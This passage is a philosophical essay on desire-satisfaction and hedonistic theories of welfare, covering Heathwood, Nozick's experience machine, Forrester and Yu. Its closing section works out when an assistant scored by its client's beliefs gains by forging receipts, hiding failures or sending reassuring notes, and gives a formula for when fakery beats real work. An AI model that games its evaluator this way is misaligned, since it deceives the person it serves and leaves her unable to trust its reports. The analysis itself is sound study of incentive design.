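Heathwood holds that a person is intrinsically pleased at a time that *p* if and only if, at that time, she intrinsically desires *p* and believes that *p*. The belief is necessary because I may want the stranger to recover, and he may recover, without my being pleased about it if I haven't heard. The belief doesn't have to be true. Al Gore was delighted for a while to have won an election that he only believed he had won. If Heathwood is right, "welfare is attitudinal pleasure" and "welfare is subjective desire satisfaction" are the same claim.

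It sounds odd to say that Gore was "pleased that he won", because he lost. Heathwood replies that a loser who believes he won and a real winner share some purely psychological attitude, whatever we call it, and that his theory is about this attitude.

Heathwood explains pleasure by desire, rather than desire by pleasure, because he thinks pleasure can't be a basic attitude. He argues that nobody can be pleased that *p* without believing that *p*, and that two distinct attitudes couldn't be necessarily connected in this way. He concludes that belief is part of what pleasure is, as being male is part of being a bachelor. This argument gives a reason to think that pleasure includes belief, but it doesn't establish that the rest of pleasure is desire.

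He tests the account on three episodes from his own life.

- **The cereal.** He wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child. He got some and hated it, so he seems to have had the desire and the belief without the pleasure. He answers that he lost the desire as soon as he tasted the cereal. He didn't take a second bite, and wanted to spit out the first.
- **The massage.** His wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders while he was working, and he enjoyed it without having wanted it. He answers that the desire arose as soon as he noticed the sensations. If she had asked whether to go on, he would have said yes.
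- **The flossing.** He wanted to floss his teeth and knew that he was doing so, but took no pleasure in it. He answers that he wanted to floss only for the sake of his teeth, and the account is about intrinsic desires.

Each of these answers is plausible on its own. But if we conclude that a desire has gone whenever the pleasure is missing, nothing could count against the theory. To test it, we need independent evidence that the person still wants the thing.

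Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, tries to supply such a case. Barbara is watching an obscure sport in a bar. She is depressed without knowing it and isn't enjoying the game. When the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him to leave it on. He does, and she feels nothing. Her request is good evidence that she still wants to watch. Smithies concludes that pleasure is a reaction to what we believe, not just a combination of belief and desire.

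Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will start to enjoy it, so Heathwood could say that she wants to watch only as a means, as he wanted to floss. We can avoid this problem by using Mara instead. Suppose that she is depressed when the message about the tapes arrives. She would still drive all night to save them if they were in danger, for no further purpose, so her desire is intrinsic. She firmly believes the message, but she feels nothing.

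Heathwood might say that Mara lacks the right sort of desire, since he now counts only *affective* desires, those in which the thing wanted genuinely appeals to the person. Smithies anticipates this reply and argues that Barbara's desire still disposes her to feel pleasure, though her depression blocks the feeling. If we define affective desires as those that always please us when we believe them satisfied, we make the theory true by definition. Heathwood avoids this circularity by treating affective desire as a basic notion and leaving it undefined, but then we have no way to tell whether Mara, who is numb, has an affective desire.

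He could say instead that she is pleased about the tapes without feeling it. But few hedonists would count that as pleasure, and they would have little reason to think it does her any good. Ross and Feinberg seem to have been right that believing one has what one wants and feeling satisfied are different things, even though the first usually causes the second. He could drop the account of pleasure and keep SDS as a theory of welfare, but SDS would then lose the support it gets from hedonism, and it would still imply that the message is worth +8 to Mara while she is too numb to enjoy it.

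### Happiness is not the same question

Heathwood later applied the same idea to happiness, following an earlier theory by Wayne Davis. Feldman (2007) examines Davis's theory in detail in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*. In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood uses "happiness" to mean a psychological state, what a person experiences at a given moment when she is in good spirits, even if only for a minute. Calling someone happy in this sense doesn't evaluate how well her life is going.

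On this theory, to be happy *that* the sun is shining is to want it to shine and believe that it is. To be unhappy about something is to be averse to it and believe that it is the case. A person is happy at a moment if the total intensity of the things she is happy about exceeds that of the things she is unhappy about. Davis counted any belief held with more than 50 per cent confidence. Heathwood doubts that someone who is 51 per cent confident that her team has won is even slightly happier for it, so he tentatively requires outright belief.

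There is a very strong case that happiness depends on whether someone believes her desires are satisfied, rather than on whether they are. We experience happiness, so someone whose experience stays exactly the same can't go from not being happy to being happy. But whether her desires are satisfied can change without her noticing, so a theory that requires actual satisfaction gives the wrong answer. Heathwood notes that the corresponding claim about welfare, that it can't change unless experience changes, is controversial. Someone can consistently accept SDS about happiness and reject it about welfare. A person with this view would say that Mara is happy about the tapes and that this happiness is good for her, but that she would have been even better off if the tapes had survived.

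Heathwood also draws the boundaries of happiness and welfare differently. Daniel Haybron had objected that eating a cracker may give someone pleasure without making her any happier. Heathwood agrees, and adds that for several weeks he had sharp pains in his head, each lasting three or four seconds, which he doesn't think made him unhappy. He therefore excludes desires directed at one's own sensations from his theory of happiness. By contrast, someone who has been waiting patiently on a subway platform is briefly and mildly happy *that* the train has come. The pleasure of the cracker still counts towards welfare, so in his view happiness is one good among others. The basic good is the subjective satisfaction of affective desires, and both happiness and sensory pleasure are instances of it.

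### The objection from deceived lives

According to SDS, a person whose most important beliefs are false can have an excellent life. Philosophers have described several such lives to show that welfare can't depend only on the mind.

The best known is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, introduced in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, in which the choice is for life. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember having plugged in. You needn't stay outside to help other people, since they can plug in too. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and expects you to refuse.

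In his 1970 essay *Death*, Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him. People ridicule him behind his back, and those who are polite to his face despise him. He never finds out, but Nagel thinks that this treatment is a misfortune for him. Shelly Kagan's example is a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his firm is doing well. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours only pretended to care about him, and his partner was embezzling the firm's money.

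The businessman gives us the clearest form of the argument:

1. If SDS is true, two people with the same desires and the same beliefs throughout their lives are equally well off.
2. The deceived businessman has the same desires and beliefs as a counterpart whose family really loves him and whose firm really prospers.
3. The counterpart is better off.

It follows that SDS is false. The first premise is a consequence of the theory, and the second is part of the story, so Heathwood has to deny the third.

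Nagel offers some support for it. It is natural to think that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad for us, and odd to think that betrayal is bad for us only because discovering it would make us unhappy. But a defender of SDS can explain the unhappiness differently. The man wants his friends to be loyal. When he learns that they aren't, believing that his desire is frustrated is enough to make him unhappy, whether or not the betrayal had already harmed him. So Nagel's argument is not decisive.

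Heathwood replies that we confuse welfare with other ways of judging a life. A deceived life may rank low in dignity, virtue or achievement, and we are right to think less of it for that, but it can still rank high in welfare.

This works best for the experience machine. Someone who has the experience of writing a great poem in the machine has written nothing, so her life does lack an achievement. It works less well for Nagel's man, who may be a brilliant surgeon and a loyal friend himself. Perhaps his false friends have injured his dignity, but most of us would feel sorry for him, as we naturally do for people when things are going badly for them. Mara's case is harder still. If her tapes burn through nobody's fault and she never finds out, she has behaved well and nobody has insulted her. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something will probably not be content to call it a loss of dignity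 or achievement.

For readers who remain unconvinced, Heathwood offers an optional revision, on which a subjective satisfaction is worth more if the belief is true. He doesn't say how much more, but suppose that truth doubles the value. Mara's belief about the tapes is then worth 8 if they have burned and 16 if they have survived. The businessman is worse off than his counterpart, as the objection requires. The revised theory is no longer a mental-state theory, since Mara's welfare now depends partly on whether the tapes survived. Heathwood thinks hedonists can make the same change by giving more weight to pleasure in things that are actually the case, so the two theories would remain identical.

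But this revision concedes less than it seems to. Mara still gains 8 from a false belief and loses 8 if she learns the truth, so she is better off not knowing that the tapes have burned. If the tapes survived but she has no belief about whether they did, their survival is still worth nothing to her. Heathwood also says nothing about false frustrations, such as Mara's mistaken belief that her brother hasn't forgiven her. It is unclear whether grief over something that never happened should count in full.

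### What people choose, and why

Researchers have run far more experiments on Nozick's example than on the others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument is best understood as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is supposed to be that contact with reality is good for us in itself. Experiments have tested both whether people refuse and why.

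Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, at least when they read something close to Nozick's text. Dan Weijers gave people the 1974 version, in which they come out of the machine every two years, and 84 per cent chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description, and 71 per cent chose reality.

Many of these people had reasons that Nozick had asked them to ignore. In Weijers's study, 34 per cent of those who chose reality disregarded some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9 per cent said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. Philosophers seem no better at following the instructions. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality rejected parts of the story or added to it, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality.

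Errors like these can't explain the whole result. If we exclude 34 per cent of the people who chose reality in Weijers's study, and keep everyone who chose the machine, about 78 per cent of those left still chose reality.

*Status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, may explain more of people's refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that it is the best explanation. Readers of Nozick's story assume that they already live in reality, so choosing reality also means keeping their present life.

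Felipe De Brigard separated the two by reversing the story. In his cases, as Rowland describes them, a reliable source tells you that you have been living in an experience machine, and you may unplug and lead a different life in reality. De Brigard put versions of this to groups of about 24 students. In one, your real life is that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. In another, you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In a third, he says nothing about the life outside. Most students preferred the machine to prison, but only about half chose to leave it in each of the other two versions. The Monaco result is more striking because the life outside was both real and luxurious. With groups this small, a single student changes the result by about four percentage points.

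Weijers tried to remove the bias in stages in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). A version with fewer distracting details reduced the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger reduced it by another 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither option would simply preserve the life he had. This reduced the share by 12 more points. Overall, it fell from 84 per cent to about 44 per cent.

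*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) concludes that the argument fails at both steps. A large majority doesn't choose reality when researchers use a clean version of the story, and when a majority does choose it, the value of reality isn't the best explanation. The paper is right that Nozick's example doesn't refute mental-state theories on its own, but the figures don't support these theories either. The machine offers much better experiences than real life. If people cared only about how their experiences felt, almost everyone should choose it for the stranger, but more than two in five did not.

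People also don't always choose what is best for them. Someone might refuse the machine out of loyalty to her sister while agreeing that she would be better off inside. Heathwood thinks that we value dignity and achievement as well as welfare, so he can accept any result of these experiments. The experiments have weakened the most famous form of the objection, but not Kagan's, because status quo bias can't explain our reaction to his businessman. Nobody offers the businessman a new life, and we aren't choosing whether to leave our own. We only compare two men who feel the same and ask which is better off.

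### If believing is enough, why do the work?

Suppose Mara can save the tapes by spending a fortnight copying them, which would lower her welfare by 3. Or she can take a harmless pill that will make her believe for the rest of her life that she has already saved them. Taking the pill would lower her welfare by 1. Either way, the belief raises her welfare by 8. On SDS, she gains 5 overall from the work and 7 from the pill, so she is better off taking the pill.

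Forrester thinks that this refutes the theory. If SDS is true, people are irrational to try to satisfy their desires when deceiving themselves would be easier. Self-deception would also be safer, since a person can get what she wants without ever believing that she has it. Yet we don't think that massive self-deception or irrational optimism makes us better off. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being". When we try to improve our lives, we mostly try to change the world, and our beliefs change only as a result.

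Heathwood can easily answer part of this objection, because he distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. A thirsty man who drinks from a poisoned river satisfies a desire, which is good in itself, but he is then ill for weeks, and his life goes worse overall. Self-deception often has the same result. A man who persuades himself that a lump is harmless enjoys his belief until the illness gets worse. We also can't believe things at will, and usually the best way to make someone believe that she has what she wants is to give it to her. But Forrester's objection concerns the cases where self-deception is easier than getting what one wants and nothing goes wrong afterwards, and Mara's pill is one of them.

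A better reply is to deny that it is always rational to do what is best for oneself. Heathwood already says this in the dissertation, when discussing a different problem. A billionaire offers you a Brand New Life that is completely alien and unappealing to you, but in which you would be better off. You turn it down because you care about your present projects. Heathwood doesn't want to call you irrational, so he suggests that your present desires may give you reasons that are independent of your welfare. He adds that we can act on desires other than the desire to think, in the future, that we are getting what we want.

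The same goes for Mara. She wants the recordings to survive, not to believe that they have survived. That desire gives her a reason to copy the tapes and no reason to take the pill, which would let them decay. So she can rationally do the work while knowing that the pill would make her slightly better off. This also explains why, as Forrester observes, we try to change the world, since our desires are about the world. SDS is compatible with this because it is a theory of what benefits us, not of what we want or ought to do.

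Heathwood admits that your reason to keep your old life might be weaker than your reason to choose the better one, in which case turning the new life down would still be irrational in a sense. For the reply to avoid this in Mara's case, her desire would have to outweigh the two extra units of welfare that the pill offers, and we could make the pill better or the work harder. The reply also doesn't address Forrester's claim that self-deception doesn't really make us better off. Heathwood has to reject that claim, as he does when he says that the deceived businessman has a good life. Hedonists have to reject it too, so the claim is no reason to prefer their theory to his, but it is a reason to look for a theory that requires the belief to be true.

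Mara can also give this reply only because the desire is hers. Under SDS, an assistant who cares only about her welfare has no reason to prefer saving the tapes to convincing her that he has saved them.

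## Requiring that the person know

On SDS, a pill that convinces Mara the tapes are safe benefits her as much as knowing that they are. A theory avoids this result if it requires, for Mara to benefit, both that the tapes survive and that she stand in some suitable relation to that fact. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* states the general requirement that a person benefits from the satisfaction of her desire that *p* only if she stands in relation *R* to *p*, where *R* might be believing, believing with good reason, knowing, or being consciously aware.

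### From true belief to awareness

Each condition in the table is stricter than the one above it. In every case the tapes are safe, and Mara meets the earlier conditions but not the new one.

| Besides the survival of the tapes, Mara must ... | A case in which she falls short |
|---|---|
| believe that they survive | She is still waiting to hear and has no opinion. |
| have good reason to believe it | A pill has made her certain that they survive, and by luck they do. |
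| know it | Her assistant, who has never lied to her before, invents a report that copies are in the archive. Unknown to them both, her brother has put copies there. |
| be consciously aware of it | She knows it but is in a dreamless sleep. |

Forrester extends the objection about self-deception to argue that true belief isn't enough. We all have some satisfied desires that we don't believe are satisfied. If true belief were enough, a person could raise her welfare by persuading herself that she has everything she wants, since some of those beliefs would happen to be true. Forrester thinks nobody can improve her life this way, even with luck. The fact has to cause the belief in the right way, and that kind of causal link also makes a belief count as knowledge.

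This argument works against the pill, but requiring good reasons would already exclude it. The argument for requiring knowledge as well has to rest on a case like the brother's, and there the stricter condition is hard to accept. Mara's tapes are safe, she is at peace about them, and she hasn't deceived herself. Forrester holds that someone whose belief that all her desires were satisfied was true but fell short of knowledge would not be well off, because such beliefs are too unreliable to secure her welfare. Forrester admits in a note that only analogies support this claim, such as the view that an organism's moral status depends partly on what it might have been. But an insecure benefit can still be a benefit, and it seems more natural to say that Mara was lucky than that she gained nothing.

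Forrester uses *awareness* to mean knowledge that is consciously present to the person. Forrester argues for requiring awareness by considering computers and *zombies*, imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experiences. Computers and zombies might know things and might even have desires, but Forrester thinks that nothing can benefit them. Requiring only knowledge would leave open the possibility that something can.

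The full theory also requires Mara to be aware that the tapes survive, to be aware that she wants them to, and to connect the two, all while she still has the desire. Suppose you want a friend to get a promotion, and she gets it without telling you. You then quarrel so badly that you no longer care, and you hear of the promotion years later. On Forrester's theory, you never benefit from it, because the desire, the fact and the awareness of it are valuable only in combination. Philosophers call such a combination an *organic unity*.

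### Ann, Beth and the park

Forrester defends the requirement with a story about twins, Ann and Beth, who have identical desires. Both want their town to refurbish its park. The work is under way, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester judges that Ann is better off and says only an awareness requirement can explain this.

That claim is too strong, because Ann is presumably pleased about the park, and a hedonist would also say that she is better off. The comparison also shows at most that awareness adds to Ann's welfare, whereas the requirement implies that Beth gains nothing without it. A better comparison would be between Beth and a third sister who also hasn't heard about the work and doesn't care about the park. If the requirement is right, the work leaves Beth no better off than this sister, and that is much less obvious.

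Readers who are unsure about the twins may find a more extreme case persuasive. An earlier draft of Forrester's paper describes someone with "impeccable but misleading evidence" that none of her desires is satisfied, when in fact all of them are. She is miserable every day. If satisfied desires benefit us whether or not we know about them, she seems to be perfectly well off, which is absurd. Forrester thinks we should treat her case like the opposite one, in which a person in an experience machine believes she has everything she wants but has none of it.

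But her misery weakens the example. If she wants not to be miserable, at least one of her desires is frustrated, so desire theorists don't have to call her perfectly well off. And even if we judge her life bad on the whole, her satisfied desires may still do her some good, as they may have for the author whose book succeeded abroad.

Forrester also argues that if nobody benefits from a satisfied desire until she learns of it, it makes sense to spend time or money finding out, and even to insure against forgetting. According to Forrester, people who reject the requirement should gladly accept a dollar to forget that their desires are satisfied. This overlooks the ordinary drawbacks of forgetting. Mara would worry again, and she might pay a second assistant to save tapes that are already safe. She might also simply mind not knowing.

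### Wanting to know as well

In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) builds a rival explanation on that last possibility. Yu keeps the simplest desire theory, which doesn't require the person to know that her desire is satisfied, and points out that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it. Someone who wants her mother to be happy will tend to look for signs of how her mother is and feel anxious if she can't tell. If she had no interest in knowing, she would hardly seem to care. We easily overlook this second desire in a thought experiment because nobody mentions it.

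In Yu's example, Parfit wants the stranger's recovery with a strength of 5 and wants to know about it with a strength of 3. When the stranger recovers and Parfit doesn't hear, he gains 5 and loses 3. He is better off by 2, which we mistake for nothing. The same figures give these results for Mara:

| | Mara knows what happened | Mara has no idea |
|---|---|---|
| **The tapes survive** | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
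| **The tapes burn** | −5 + 3 = −2 | −5 − 3 = −8 |

On this theory, the tapes' survival makes a difference of 10 whether or not Mara knows, and knowing makes a difference of 6 whether the news is good or bad. These figures leave out her relief or grief. If Forrester is right, the effects of survival and knowledge can't be added in this way, because the tapes can benefit her only once she knows they survived.

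Yu argues that Parfit's wish to know what happens to the stranger is conditional on there being something to know, so his ignorance starts to count against him at about the time of the recovery. This is a reply to the possible objection that the wish is already frustrated on the day they meet, long before the recovery, so that the loss comes too early to hide the gain.

Yu's proposal improves on the idea that we round small benefits down to nothing. Suppose that Parfit regularly meets strangers and strongly wants each of them to recover, and they all do. Together the benefits are no longer small, but each comes with a frustrated wish to know, which offsets part of the gain. If Parfit has no wish to know, Yu's theory implies that he gets the full 5.

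### Two Parfits, a regress and a dog

Forrester replies by imagining two Parfits in different universes, who each hope that the number of atoms in their universe is prime. It is prime in only one of the universes, and neither man ever finds out. If they hope for a prime with a strength of 1 and want to know with a strength of 10, Yu's theory puts their well-being at −9 and −11, a difference small enough that we could easily mistake it for a tie. If we swap the strengths, the theory puts them at +9 and −11. They still seem equally well off, but the difference is now too large for us to have simply overlooked it. Forrester adds that we nearly always want a thing much more than we want to know whether we have it.

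Yu concedes much of this. Someone may want people to flourish centuries from now, and may be willing to give far more money to help them flourish than to learn whether they will. On Yu's theory, that person benefits greatly if they do flourish. Yu finds this hard to defend and doesn't claim to have solved the problem of remote desires.

But the comparison looks different if we replace the two Parfits with two Maras who are still waiting to hear about their tapes. The first Mara's tapes are safe and the second's have burned. Yu's theory puts them at 2 and −8, and many people will agree that the first is better off. The Maras are as ignorant as the Parfits, so if we judge the two pairs differently, it is probably because the number of atoms has so little to do with anyone's life, not because nobody knows the answer.

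Forrester also argues that if every desire *necessarily* comes with a desire to know whether it is satisfied, then the desire to know comes with another, and so on without end. Most of our welfare would then depend on what we know about our own knowledge, unless these extra desires were very weak, in which case they couldn't offset the benefits that Yu wants them to offset. Yu avoids the regress by claiming only that desires *usually* come with a desire to know. It is also natural for the series to stop early. Mara will telephone the archive to find out about the tapes, but she won't do anything to find out whether she knows about them.

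The other side of the dilemma is that some creatures may have no wish to know. Forrester's example is a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its owner is home. Yet it seems to become better off only when it finds him.

Yu has a fairly good answer. The dog surely wants to be *with* its owner, which doesn't require a concept of knowledge, and that desire stays frustrated as long as he hides. The example also causes some trouble for Forrester, whose theory requires the dog to be aware of what it wants, although it presumably has no concept of wanting. Forrester responds that a creature needs the relevant concepts to desire something but not to be aware of something. This may be right, but the argument against Yu then depends on a disputable claim about animal minds. Forrester's strongest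 objection is the one about the two Parfits, and it works only for desires as remote as theirs.

### The experience requirement

Not knowing about something is different from its having no effect on your experience, although the two often go together. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues for hedonism from the *experience requirement*, the view that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experiences feel. A common and more exact version is that two people can't differ in welfare unless their experiences feel different.

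The exact version of the experience requirement implies that Mara is no better off if she knows her tapes are safe than if a perfect deception gives her the same experiences. According to Forrester, she benefits from the tapes only in the first case. Anyone who thinks knowledge makes this difference therefore has to reject the exact version, even though the knowledge and experience requirements both imply that Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about.

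The experience requirement can also count something as a harm when a requirement that the person know about it would not. The heir cheated out of money he never expected may have fewer holidays without knowing why.

One argument for the experience requirement is that only sentient beings have any welfare. Nothing is good or bad for a rock, and the obvious explanation is that it feels nothing. But even if a being must be capable of experience for anything to benefit it, it may not have to experience each benefit. If welfare depends on getting what genuinely attracts us, then only a being with feelings can have the relevant desires, but it need not notice when they are satisfied. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, stresses that a desire theory can count only felt desires without accepting the experience requirement. This also weakens Forrester's argument from zombies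 and computers. If zombies and computers can't feel attracted to anything, they lack the desires that matter, and we don't need an awareness requirement to explain why nothing benefits them.

### Whether a loss must be known

A *two-sided* knowledge requirement applies to both benefits and harms, so a frustrated desire harms a person only if she knows that it is frustrated. A *one-sided* requirement applies only to benefits, so a frustration she doesn't know about still does its full harm. Bramble's experience requirement explicitly covers both benefit and harm. Forrester defines the awareness requirement for benefits alone, and the examples differ on whether harm also requires awareness.

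In one example, Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants equally strongly not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman and later learns that he is Kent. Forrester says she starts out well off and becomes worse off when she learns the truth. Suppose both desires have a strength of 5. Under a one-sided requirement, the kiss brings her +5 and −5 from the start, so her discovery changes nothing. She goes from +5 to 0 only under the two-sided requirement, on which a frustration doesn't count until she knows about it. But Forrester also says that someone can be badly off while believing she is well off. If "badly off" means below zero rather than just lacking benefits, then frustrations she doesn't know about must be able to harm her.

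We also need to know what the bad counterpart of a satisfied desire is. Shelly Kagan objects that if you want something and don't get it, you may only be missing a good, which can't make your life worse than neutral. Heathwood replies that if you don't care whether it is sunny, a cloudy day is neither good nor bad for you. If you want sun, you seem worse off than that, so something about your situation must be bad in itself.

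This bad thing could be the frustrated desire, or it could be what Heathwood calls a *satisfied aversion*, an aversion to something that is the case. He argues that the two are different. A very simple creature might hate a taste without being able to imagine its absence, so it would have an aversion but no desire for the taste to stop. This holds only for felt desires and aversions. If wanting is just a disposition to act, a disposition to get rid of the taste is already a desire for its absence. Conversely, a traveller on a Scottish train hears a rumour of free beer and would love one, but won't mind at all if the rumour is false. It isn't clear that the lack of beer is positively bad for him. Heathwood tentatively concludes that only satisfied aversions are bad in themselves, but allows that reasonable people may disagree.

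So a good test of the two requirements should involve a loss that the person would hate, rather than just a missed treat. Suppose that Mara keeps her grandmother's ring in a bank vault. She never wears it and would never sell it, but she wants it to be there and hates the thought of losing it. We can count this desire and aversion together as a single attitude of strength 6. A thief takes the ring, but she never finds out, and the loss doesn't affect anything she experiences. In the first two columns, she is sure that the ring is there. In the last two, she has heard that thieves once emptied some of the boxes, and she has no opinion about hers.

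| | Sure, and the ring is there | Sure, but it is gone | No opinion, and it is there | No opinion, and it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simplest desire theory** | +6 | −6 | +6 | −6 |
| **One-sided requirement** | +6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Two-sided requirement** | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SDS** | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |

If Mara is sure she still has her ring, then even on the two-sided requirement the theft leaves her worse off, like the victim of the unnoticed libel. But if she has no opinion about whether she still has it, the requirement implies that the theft makes no difference to her welfare. It is hard to believe that the thief does her no harm merely because an earlier burglary had left her unsure.

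Yu makes a similar objection with two businessmen who want love and respect but have no beliefs about whether they get them. Only one is loved, and he seems to have the better life, but on the two-sided requirement both get nothing. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that structural problems make the original businessman story unreliable as evidence about welfare, and Yu's variation may share them. The theft case is a useful check because it doesn't involve a whole life of false friendships.

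Both cases are compatible with a one-sided requirement, on which people must know that a desire is satisfied to benefit from it, but a frustrated desire can harm them without their knowing. On this view, the unloved businessman is worse off than the loved one because his frustrated desire harms him, even if the loved one gains nothing. For the same reason, comparing safe tapes with burned ones during Mara's months of waiting can't refute every knowledge requirement. To test the one-sided requirement, we have to compare having a desire that is satisfied without the person's knowledge with not having that desire. Yu does this with two versions of Parfit's stranger case. In both, the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it and Parfit has no wish to know, but he wants the recovery in only one. Yu finds it plausible that Parfit's life goes slightly better in the version where he wants it.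 People who share Parfit's reaction to the stranger will disagree.

But under the one-sided requirement, Parfit's frustrated desire harms him if the stranger dies, even if Parfit never hears about it. Likewise, the fan of prime numbers gains nothing if the number of atoms is prime but suffers a loss if it isn't. These unknown harms are as strange as the unknown benefits that the knowledge requirement was meant to remove. A two-sided requirement removes the harms too, but only by making some thefts harmless. So neither version gives the natural answer about both the stranger and the ring, and knowledge is probably not what distinguishes the two cases.

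The two versions also differ on whether Mara should find out what happened to the tapes. Suppose her desire that they survive has a strength of 8, she has no settled belief about whether they did, and she thinks there is one chance in four that they are safe. She can find out by opening a letter from the archive. On the one-sided requirement, good news would raise her welfare by 8 and bad news would not lower it, since the loss already counts against her, so opening the letter would raise her welfare by 2 on average. On the two-sided requirement, good news would raise it by 8 and bad news would lower it by 8, so opening the letter would lower it by 4 on average. Forrester's argument that it is rational to pay to learn whether our desires are satisfied therefore always holds only on the one-sided version. On the two-sided version, Mara does better to leave the letter unopened whenever she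 thinks the tapes are more likely lost than safe, and a friend who cared only about her welfare would have a reason to hide it from her.

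## What each standard rewards when someone else controls the evidence

A friend might hide the archive's letter from Mara out of kindness. An assistant whose next job depends on her opinion has a self-interested reason to hide it. The assistant also usually controls far more of the evidence, deciding both what happens to the tapes and most of what Mara will ever see of the result. If she keeps rehiring whoever scores highest, each theory of when a satisfied desire benefits her can serve as a scoring rule, and we can work out which way of doing the job scores best under each one.

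Suppose there are three ways of doing the job, with imaginary figures:

- **Open work.** The assistant copies the tapes and plays the copies to Mara. This costs 3 and succeeds nine times in ten. She believes that the recordings survive if they do, and learns of the failure if they don't.
- **Silent work.** The assistant copies the tapes just as well, sends the copies to the archive and tells her nothing. This costs only 2. One time in five she comes to believe that the recordings are safe, whether or not they are.
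- **Fakery.** The assistant saves nothing and sends her a forged receipt from the archive. This costs 1 and convinces her 95 times in 100.

Mara's desire has a strength of 10. The score is 10 times the chance of whatever the rule counts, minus a penalty, which we can think of as time taken from other clients.

| | Chance that they survive | Chance that she believes it | Chance of both | Score if the fact counts | Score if belief counts | Score if true belief counts |
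|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open work** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| **Silent work** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | **7** | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Fakery** | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −1 | **8.5** | −1 |

Silent work scores highest if only the safety of the tapes counts, fakery if only Mara's belief that they are safe counts, as on SDS, and open work if her belief must also be true. These scores leave out the harm of frustrated desires. Including it lowers some scores but doesn't change which option scores highest under each rule.

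Because the example gives Mara only one desire, a rule based on the facts favours an assistant who tells her nothing. If she also wants to know what became of the tapes, as Yu thinks people usually do, only open work satisfies that desire. Open work then does better on the facts as well, as long as knowing is worth more to her than the 1 lost by playing her the copies.

The low score for silent work in the last column is harder to explain away. If the assistant can't reach Mara, a rule that requires true belief gives it almost no reason to save the tapes for her benefit, and a rule that requires knowledge gives it none, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Forrester accepts a similar result in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*. If you can bring about what a friend wants either while she wants it or at some other time, and she will never find out, Forrester thinks you have no reason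 to prefer one time to the other, because nobody, including your friend, could complain about your choice. But the fact that Mara can't complain about something she will never hear of is poor evidence that it doesn't matter to her. Most of us would still expect the assistant to save the tapes, though this might be because it promised to or for her father's sake, so our reaction doesn't refute the requirement.

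SDS and Forrester's theory also reward reminders, because both count only what Mara is thinking about. An assistant who has forged one receipt can raise the SDS score further by sending her a cheerful note about the tapes every Sunday.

### When the tapes are already lost

Now suppose that damp ruined the tapes before the assistant opened the boxes. The assistant can tell Mara, which doesn't change its score, or conceal the loss, which lowers its score by 1. Assume for now that concealment always works. Nothing can now satisfy her desire, so we have to count harms. A frustrated desire is worth −10 whenever it counts under the theory.

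| | Confess | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| **The fact counts** | −10 | −11 |
| **Belief counts (SDS)** | −10 | +9 |
| **Two-sided knowledge requirement** | −10 | −1 |
| **One-sided knowledge requirement** | −10 | −11 |

A two-sided requirement gives the assistant no reason to fake the job at the start, because a forged receipt can't give her knowledge that the tapes are safe. Once the tapes are lost, though, all the assistant can still affect is whether she knows, and her knowing is what makes the loss count against her. Concealment then beats confession by 9. It would still win if she had an 80 per cent chance of finding out, since the expected score would be −1 − 8 = −9. (This ignores her anger at the lie, which could easily tip the balance.)

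Together, the two examples favour an assistant who works hard, reports successes and hides failures. If we count only true beliefs and known losses, work with failures reported honestly is worth 5, and the same work with failures hidden is worth 5.9.

It matters here whether the theory requires knowledge or only true belief. If Mara gets the same receipt whether or not the copying worked, she arguably doesn't know that her tapes are safe, even in the nine cases in ten where they are. If the theory strictly requires knowledge, routinely hiding failures would then destroy the benefit of the successes too. But the assistant can avoid this by playing her the good copies and forging a receipt only for the bad ones.

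The one-sided requirement and the simplest desire theory both favour confession, but only because concealment has some drawback. Without that drawback, the two options would tie. Neither theory values candour for its own sake, so any further reason to tell Mara has to come from her other desires. A wish to know counts in favour of telling her. A strong enough desire not to grieve would make concealment better for her, as Feinberg's dying man may have been better off in one respect for his friends' silence. Whether to tell her then depends on how much each desire matters to her, but the assistant makes that decision and has something to gain from her not knowing.

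### When faking pays

To see when fakery beats real work under a score based on belief, let *d* be the strength of Mara's desire, or more generally what is at stake in her believing. Real work costs *C* and convinces her with probability *P*. A fake costs *c* and convinces her with probability *p*. With probability *q*, someone later exposes the fake, and the assistant pays a penalty *F*. Real work then scores *dP* − *C*, and the fake scores *dp* − *c* − *qF*. The fake wins if

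*C* − *c* > *d*(*P* − *p*) + *qF*.

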